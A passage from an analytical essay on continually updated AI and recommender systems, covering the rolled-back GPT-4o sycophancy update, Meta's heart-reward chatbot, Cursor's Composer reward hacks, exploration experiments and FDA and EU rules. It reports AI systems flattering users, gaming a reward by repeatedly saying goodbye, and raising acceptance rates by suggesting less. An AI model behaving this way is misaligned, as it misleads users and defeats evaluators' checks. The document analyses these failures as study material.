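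Changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect together. Suppose the main reward gives a balanced answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.4 points. The balanced answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the ratings.

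OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds to block a release even if the A/B results were good.

### When the check repeats the training signal

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward used the same kind of feedback. If people rate flattery more highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and its ratings in the A/B test rise. Testing the model on more users would measure that rise more precisely but would not expose the problem.

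A randomized test at Meta provides clearer evidence. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they put on predicted hearts, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million live prompts:

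| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A KL penalty toward the original model didn't prevent either behavior.

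About one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a million prompts produce roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,280 for the most heavily trained version. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent when many come from the same person.

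Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of heart reactions. If it had been the only release test, it would have favored the version that said goodbye most often. The separate helpfulness score and a reading of the transcripts revealed the problem. Han and colleagues had also found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to return the following week. But that correlation came from ordinary use, and it doesn't show that earning hearts by ending conversations brings people back.

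*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a video recommendation system, argues that training directly on user feedback, rather than on a model that predicts it, reduces reward hacking because direct feedback reflects what users prefer. Direct feedback does stop a policy from exploiting replies that the reward model wrongly predicts users will like. But wrong predictions of this kind don't explain the problems at Meta, where users did send more hearts. They don't explain Composer's problems either, since its rewards came from real users and the faults lay in how Cursor converted their responses into numbers.

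### Update frequency and update size

The three main cases differ widely in how often they release a new version:

| System | Signal | Typical interval | Checks described | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | None before each release | Fewer suggestions, higher accept rate |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | As little as 5 hours | Test suites, monitoring, A/B tests | Small gains; two reward hacks fixed |
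| GPT-4o | Several rewards, including ratings | 2 to 3 months | Offline tests, expert testing, A/B test | Rolled back |

The interval between updates and the size of each update are separate settings. In the PPO example, 17 updates raised a reminder's share from 2.5% to more than half. That many updates would take 26 to 34 hours at Tab's fastest pace, three and a half days at Composer's, and almost a year and a half on a monthly schedule. Limiting the size of each update therefore doesn't limit how far a policy can move in a week unless the engineers also limit the number of updates.

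None of the three accounts reports how much one live update changes the policy. The Composer 2 report says that updates in the main training change the weights of its roughly trillion-parameter model so little that the changes compress to a few gigabytes. But a small change in weights can produce a large change in behavior.

Frequent releases let engineers correct mistakes quickly, but they can also hide a slow decline in quality. Suppose each new checkpoint is 0.2% worse than the one before, and the tests detect only drops of at least 1%. Composer's fastest schedule allows about 34 releases a week. If engineers compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, quality could fall by more than 6% in a week without failing a test. Comparing every checkpoint with the same older version would reveal the decline after about six releases, or 30 hours.

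### Learning from the code users keep

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer signal than whether programmers accept suggestions to train CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. When the assistant offers a completion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished working there, it takes whatever code is now between those two parts. A language model trims this code to the length of a reasonable suggestion, a checking step filters out poor examples, and the completion model learns to reproduce the rest.

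This is close to full feedback, because the finished code shows what a good suggestion would have been, whereas a rejection shows only that one of Tab's suggestions was wrong. But the suggestion on the screen may influence what the programmer writes, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a temporary workaround.

Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team meanwhile kept changing how it extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the training data, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from continued learning. Among external users, the acceptance rate was 25.0% with the original model and 37.6% with the Echo model. This suggests the gain wasn't limited to Tencent's programmers, although the study doesn't describe how users were assigned to the two models.

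A model can raise its acceptance rate by making suggestions less often, although Dong and colleagues call their production measures "un-gamifiable". In their own training, too many examples that teach the model to offer nothing made it overly cautious. With 50,000 examples, one of these for every ten others worked best.

The second measure, the share of code written by the assistant, helps detect whether the assistant makes too few suggestions. It rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative increase of about 9%, compared with 39% for the acceptance rate. The assistant therefore probably became more useful, but by less than the increase in its acceptance rate. The accepted suggestions may have become shorter, or the assistant may have made fewer suggestions.

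### Deployments with a control group

Testing whether continued updates help requires a group of users who keep the old model. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, reports such a test at a maker of electric vehicles, where a model ranks potential customers for sales staff to call. One version stayed frozen for 160 days. The other started from the same model and updated monthly, using a tenth of the original learning rate. The company randomly assigned 280 sales specialists in two provinces:

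| Province | Orders with updates | Orders with frozen model | Difference | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,142 | 2,046 | +4.7% | 0.047 |
| B | 2,653 | 2,441 | +8.7% | 0.002 |

If orders arrive independently, the differences are about 1.5 standard errors in province A and 3.0 in province B. The evidence from province B is fairly strong, but province A's result is weaker than its p-value suggests.

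In province A, the updated version trailed by an average of 5.9% for about the first 70 days, which Zhang describes as a warm-up period. But each update needs 30 days of sales results, so on the schedule described, both groups would have used the same model for about the first month. Most of the early differences, including the updated version's 12.5% lead in province B in January, must then reflect chance or differences between the sales teams.

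The updates also introduced a new training objective, which compares leads with one another instead of scoring each one separately. In offline tests, 6.4% of the frozen model's top 10,000 leads converted. Updating the model raised this to 6.6% with the old objective and 7.6% with the new one. A third group whose model was updated once with the new objective and then frozen would have shown how much the later updates added. Zhang argues that the benefits compound over time, but reports identical offline scores after one round of updates and after four.

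SalesLoop also gives its model little reward for finding customers it previously missed. It divides the reward for a sale by log₂(rank + 1), using the rank from the model in use at the time, so a buyer at rank 10,000 counts about a thirteenth as much as an equally fast buyer at rank 1. Staff concentrate on the leads near the top, which makes those leads more likely to buy. Both effects favor the existing ranking, and Zhang leaves deliberate exploration to future work.

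A shorter test on the shopping site Taobao better isolated the effect of the updates. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the site's homepage. The test compared the system with and without daily reinforcement learning for ten days. The daily updates consistently raised the click rate and a measure of page views. However, a main part of the reward came from a model that predicts clicks, so the higher click rate could mean that the suggestions became more useful or just more tempting.

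A separate 30-day test of the whole new system found 10.3% more orders and 3.7% higher seven-day retention. These measures are less closely tied to the reward, but the test did not measure the effect of the daily updates alone.

Neither company tested different update sizes. Zhang used the same reduced learning rate for everyone in the treatment group, and Xu and colleagues only turned the daily updates on or off. To test the effect of update size, a company would need at least two groups of users with the same starting model, reward and schedule but different limits on each update. Each group's model would also have to learn only from its own users, since otherwise the model with larger updates would change the data the other model learns from.

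## The case for the smaller update, and its costs

None of these companies compared updates of different sizes, so the case for small updates rests mainly on reasoning. A company knows how its current policy performs and can only estimate how a new one will. A bad change may do harm before it shows up in the data, and some of that harm may be permanent, while a good change will usually still be available next month. If mistakes do more harm than delays, the system should stay close to its current policy.

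### Unequal losses

Suppose a change to the clinic's reminders has a 70% chance of gaining 1 unit of benefit over the next year and a 30% chance of losing 5. Its average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the clinic shouldn't adopt it on current evidence, even though it will probably work. The change would be worth making on average if the possible loss were less than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33 units.

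The clinic can also find out more before it decides. In the next table, gains build up evenly through the year, and a check after a tenth of the year shows correctly whether the change works. The columns differ in how the harm behaves:

| Choice | Harm stops when the clinic reverses the change | Everyone exposed suffers the full harm | One exposure harms everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
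| Change for everyone, never check | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Change for everyone, then check | 0.55 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Try it on 10% of patients, then check | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.86 |

If the clinic can stop the harm by reversing the change, a trial is worth 0.62, and changing everything at once and checking promptly is worth nearly as much. The two options differ only in how many people get the change before the check, so the trial is better whenever the possible loss is above 2.33, the same break-even point as before.

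Limiting the trial matters much more when harm is permanent. But if a single exposure harms everyone, as with the reminder that offended a whole community, a trial is as dangerous as a full launch. The clinic should then keep its current policy unless it can learn about the change some other way.

Tests are also sometimes wrong. If the check were wrong 10% of the time, the trial's value in the first column would fall from 0.62 to 0.42. At an error rate of about 31%, the clinic would do just as well by never changing.

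The argument so far supports a trial, which is different from a small update. Suppose the clinic moves everyone a tenth of the way towards the new policy and the effect is a tenth as large. The average loss shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08, but it is still a loss unless the clinic learns from it, and small changes are hard to learn from. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%, an A/B test needs about 390 patients per group, compared with about 39,000 for an improvement from 50% to 51%. Giving the whole change to a tenth of the patients exposes few people and produces a much clearer result, though it can miss effects that appear only when everyone gets the change, such as congestion when drivers all move to the same road.

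### When the current policy is the problem

The table gives "never change" a value of zero, which hides any losses the current policy is already causing, and a company may not know how large those losses are. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a large American firm that rejects 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The firm never learns how those applicants would have done in an interview, so its records omit the main loss from its screening policy.

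The data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the applications from before 2018, then let them choose whom to interview from the later ones:

1. A supervised model scores each applicant by the estimated chance that the firm would hire that person after an interview.
2. An upper-confidence algorithm starts from the same estimate and adds a bonus for applicants whose backgrounds are unusual in the training data.

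Both algorithms retrained after every 100 applicants. Since the firm had interviewed only some of the people they chose, Li and colleagues reweighted the known results to estimate the rest:

| Who chooses | Estimated share of interviews that lead to a hire | Black and Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Upper-confidence algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

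At these rates, 100 hires take 1,000 interviews under the recruiters' policy, about 310 with the supervised model and 370 with the exploring algorithm. A cautious firm that stays close to a poor policy keeps most of that policy's faults. If it gave a tenth of its interview slots to the exploring algorithm, its hiring rate would rise only from 10% to 11.7%.

The reweighting would be misleading if recruiters noticed good qualities that the data omit. Li and colleagues tested this using the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners. If screeners could spot hidden quality, the strict ones should have picked better candidates than the lenient ones, but they didn't. Results from actual interviews point the same way. Among interviewed applicants, the firm had hired 20% of those ranked in the top quarter only by the exploring algorithm, compared with 6% of those ranked there only by a model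 of the recruiters' preferences.

The study is still a reconstruction from old records. The algorithms could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed, and "success" means that a manager made an offer and the applicant accepted, so the measure includes any bias in the managers' judgment. The results are also stronger evidence against the recruiters' policy than for exploration. The supervised model, which never explores, had the higher estimated hiring rate over the whole period. Its rate seemed to decline over time until it matched the exploring algorithm's, but the estimates are too noisy to establish a difference between the two.

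### Noise and speed

Small updates average out noise, but they also make the system slow to notice real changes. A running average shows the trade-off exactly. After each result, the clinic updates its estimate of a reminder's success rate by

new estimate = old estimate + η × (result − old estimate).

A result from k rounds ago has weight η(1 − η)^k. If results are independent, the variance of the estimate is the variance of one result times the sum of the squared weights, which is η / (2 − η). After a sudden change in the true rate, the remaining gap is multiplied by 1 − η each round, so it halves after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − η) rounds.

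| Step size η | Share of noise variance that remains | Rounds to cover half of a sudden change | Typical error when the rate is stable at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 69 | 3.5 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 5% | 7 | 11.5 percentage points |

Which step is better depends on how noisy each result is and how often the rate changes. Suppose the rate keeps switching between 60% and 40%. If each round is one patient, the smaller step has the lower average squared error no matter how often the rate switches, because single results are so noisy. If each round is a day with 25 patients, the daily average is much more reliable, and the larger step does better whenever the switches are between about two weeks and 11 years apart.

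For a rate that drifts gradually, the best step size is roughly the typical drift per round divided by the typical noise in one result, so an engineer needs some estimate of both to choose a sensible step. If each update uses one patient's result, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, a step of 0.01 suits a rate that drifts by about half a percentage point per patient. That drift would be fast for a real clinic, which should probably use an even smaller step.

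### Regret when the best option changes

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed option, so it may not reflect the losses from reacting slowly. *Dynamic regret* instead uses the best option in each round as the comparison.

In the earlier example, where two reminders swap success rates of 60% and 40% after 5,000 patients, switching at the right moment brings in 6,000 people, compared with 5,000 for using either reminder throughout. Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, guarantees an average of at least about 4,830, because its ordinary regret, the average shortfall from the best single reminder, is at most 167.

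The clinic can get a better guarantee by restarting Exp3 every 2,000 patients, although each restart discards everything Exp3 has learned. Within each block, Exp3's expected regret against the best fixed reminder is at most about 75, which adds up to about 372 over five blocks. The switch comes in the middle of the third block, where the best fixed reminder brings in about 200 fewer people than switching at the right moment would. The dynamic regret is therefore at most about 572, and the clinic brings in at least about 5,430 people on average.

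In general, if there are K options and the best one changes S times in T rounds, restarting after every B rounds limits dynamic regret to about

T × √(2K ln K / B) + S × B.

The first term is the regret from relearning after each restart, and the second allows for losing one block to each change. With the best block length, the bound grows as S^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If the number of changes is fixed, having eight times as many patients multiplies the bound by 4, whereas it would multiply ordinary regret by only about 2.8.

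If changes keep coming at a steady rate, S grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. Methods that don't restart have the same problem in the worst case, because Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's lower bound for bandits applies separately to each stretch between changes, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of stretches. The average loss per patient then doesn't shrink to zero, however long the clinic runs.

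A restart is a very large update because it returns the policy to even probabilities all at once. A gentler way to cope with change is to keep exploring. Suppose the default works for 50% of patients, and a reminder's success rate rises from 40% to 60%. About 50 new results would usually be enough to notice the improvement. If the clinic sends that reminder to 1% of patients, collecting those results takes 5,000 patients, and the clinic misses about 500 successes it would have had by sending everyone the reminder. At 10%, it takes 500 patients and misses about 50.

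While nothing changes, a 10% exploration rate loses about 10 successes per 1,000 patients, compared with 1 at a 1% rate. The higher rate produces more successes overall if an improvement like this occurs more than once every 50,000 patients. A clinic with very stable patients should therefore explore less.

Li and colleagues simulated a similar change in their hiring data. They gradually raised the quality of Black applicants until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed, and held everyone else's quality constant. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner. The supervised model eventually caught up, but it learned slowly because it had selected so few Black applicants to begin with. The gap was largest when the improving group was one the supervised model rarely selected. The scenario is deliberately extreme, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how much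 a real firm could expect to benefit.

### When caution stops the data

A system that avoids untried actions gets no data on them, so a greedy system can keep choosing an inferior action. Ordinary A/B tests can make the problem worse, because they tend to undervalue exploration. Suppose exploring reduces the test group's viewing time by 1% but produces data that improve recommendations enough to raise everyone's viewing time by 1.5%. If both groups use a model trained on all the data, the control group gains 1.5% and the test group only 0.5%. The test would show a loss of about 1%, even though both groups are better off.

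Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) report this problem at Meta in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*. They added a bonus to the ranking of short videos on topics a user had rarely seen. For three weeks, the test and control groups shared a model trained on everyone's data. The test group played more videos, but its lead then began to shrink. For the next two weeks, each group had a model trained only on its own data, and the lead grew again.

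The overall increase was about 0.5%. The pattern fits the explanation that the control group had been benefiting from the test group's exploration. But the two phases ran one after the other, so novelty or a change in users' habits could also have contributed.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports Google's live experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. The experiments tested whether exploration helps new videos find an audience. An ordinary A/B test can't show this because both groups draw on the same videos, so a video that becomes popular through exploration in one group also becomes popular in the other.

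They therefore split the videos as well as the users. Each group had 5% of the users, who saw only that group's own 5% of the videos, and all of a creator's videos went to the same group. The control group used the normal recommender. In the other group, the recommender reserved some slots for videos that were new or had little response so far.

A video lost this help once it had received a set number of positive responses. Su and colleagues then counted only the responses it earned afterwards, so that the extra exposure couldn't inflate the result directly:

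| Positive responses after the help ended | Time allowed | Increase in the number of such videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The gap between the groups also widened over time, and Su and colleagues found that creators in the exploring group were making more successful videos. The system's decisions had changed what people produced, and no estimate from old logs would have included that effect.

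More successful videos don't necessarily make viewers happier, so Su and colleagues tested that separately. For four weeks, they hid a random share of all videos from some users, with a different selection for each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell and kept falling throughout the test, and the harm grew roughly linearly with the share of videos hidden. This supports the idea that a larger choice of videos is valuable, but the test removed videos rather than adding them, and Su and colleagues warn that the benefit may level off.

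In another experiment, Su and colleagues tested the effect of exploratory data alone. They collected separate logs from two groups of users, each 5% of the total, with exploration for only one group. They trained a model on each log, then used both models in the same recommender, without exploration. The model trained on the exploratory data was less uncertain and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Since only the training data differed, this is strong evidence that avoiding exploration can make later decisions worse.

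They also tried a version of Thompson sampling that estimates uncertainty from the last layer of the ranking network. Over six weeks, with 0.3% of traffic in each group, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. In a separate test that divided the videos between groups, this method increased the number of videos that passed 100 or 1,000 responses within a week by 5% to 6%, far less than the reserved slots did.

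Recommendation platforms can explore with little harm because a disappointing recommendation wastes only a few seconds of a viewer's time. A hospital or a bank often can't explore that safely, even if it would learn as much.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators face the same question about when to judge a change. Some experts want public agencies to assess an algorithm before adopting it, to avoid preventable harm. Others want agencies to assess it afterwards, because nobody has enough information at adoption. Henderson and colleagues suggest that learning systems could partly reconcile these views, since random exploration lets an agency measure an algorithm's effects during a gradual rollout and adjust or stop it.

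The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for most of the assessment in advance but lets a manufacturer apply it to later versions. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
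- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with standards that each update must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This includes changes that software makes automatically, which the guidance calls "continuous learning". Releasing an update that misses its performance standard would depart from the plan and could lead to legal action. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes.

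In the current edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025, the FDA still asks for the same three parts. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also covers monitoring in real use and criteria for rolling back an update. It isn't binding, but it is based on a December 2022 law that lets the FDA approve such plans.

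These plans specify which parts of a device may change and how well the changed device must perform, which is different from limiting how far a model's weights or probabilities may move. A large change can qualify if the plan describes it and it passes the tests, but any change outside the plan may need a new application, even if it is small.

Automatic updates can mean repeated attempts at those tests, which makes it more likely that an inadequate update will pass by chance. Suppose a device must detect at least 90% of cases in a test on 200 patients with a disease. An update with a true detection rate of 88% has about a 22% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries a new update of that quality every month, each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 95%. A protocol therefore needs to account for repeated attempts, for instance by requiring a wider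 margin or a larger test.

The 2024 edition also guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has an update plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any planned changes, so that a series of small declines doesn't lower the standard.

The plans permit improvements but don't require them. The FDA doesn't consider it a departure from the plan if a manufacturer never makes the planned changes. The rules therefore guard against harmful updates much more directly than against harm from keeping a poor model.

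Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system learns from later. Small updates don't meet that requirement by themselves. The bank with the overly strict threshold changed nothing when it retrained, yet its refusals kept biasing its data.

These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation of July 8, 2026 entered into force on July 27, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the standalone group includes AI used in employment and credit assessment,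 so the earlier date would apply to a résumé screener or a lender's scoring model.

### What each kind of caution protects against

Small steps, pessimistic choices and baseline constraints can give opposite advice about the same change. The next table applies each of them to the clinic, with a baseline constraint that allows a 10% loss:

| Situation | Small-step update | Pessimistic choice | Baseline constraint |
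|---|---|---|---|
| A new reminder worked for 2,400 of 4,000 randomly chosen patients, and the default works half the time | Switches over several updates | Switches at once | Allows an immediate switch |
| Nobody has ever received the new reminder | Gives no reason to try it | Never sends it | Allows a try once the budget can cover a failure |
| Urgent texts work well when rare and badly when constant | Leaves time to notice the decline | Switches fully if the estimate is precise, even though it is misleading | Allows the switch, and may exceed its limit before the estimates catch up |
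| The default stops working | Moves away gradually | Stays until the default's low estimate falls below another reminder's | Keeps returning to the default |

A small update protects against estimates that become wrong as the policy changes. It is most useful when people react to the system in ways that the existing data can't show. It does nothing about an estimate that was wrong from the start, and it delays changes that the evidence already supports.

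For the reminder in the first row, the KL-penalized update at η = 20 would raise its share from 2.5% to 17%, 60%, 92% and then 99%. If the clinic updates once per 1,000 patients, it would have about 130 fewer successes than if it switched at once. The clinic gains little from the slower change because the trial had already measured the reminder's success rate to within about two percentage points.

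A pessimistic choice protects against lucky results in small samples. It suits a one-time decision from a fixed log better than a live system, where it can exclude good options because there is too little evidence for them. It also depends on good uncertainty estimates, and penalizing uncertainty often lowered performance in the robotics tests.

A baseline constraint limits how much performance experiments can lose in total, provided the baseline still works after them. It guarantees very little if the baseline is poor. The firm in the hiring study could satisfy a 10% limit even if only 9% of its interviews led to a hire.

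Using all three together can make a system more cautious than its designers intend. In the second row, the baseline constraint would eventually let the clinic try the new reminder, but a pessimistic choice would still block it, and the clinic would learn nothing about it. None of the three helps if the reward is wrong. In the GPT-4o update that was rolled back, a low estimate of user ratings could have been accurate and still favored a model that flattered people.
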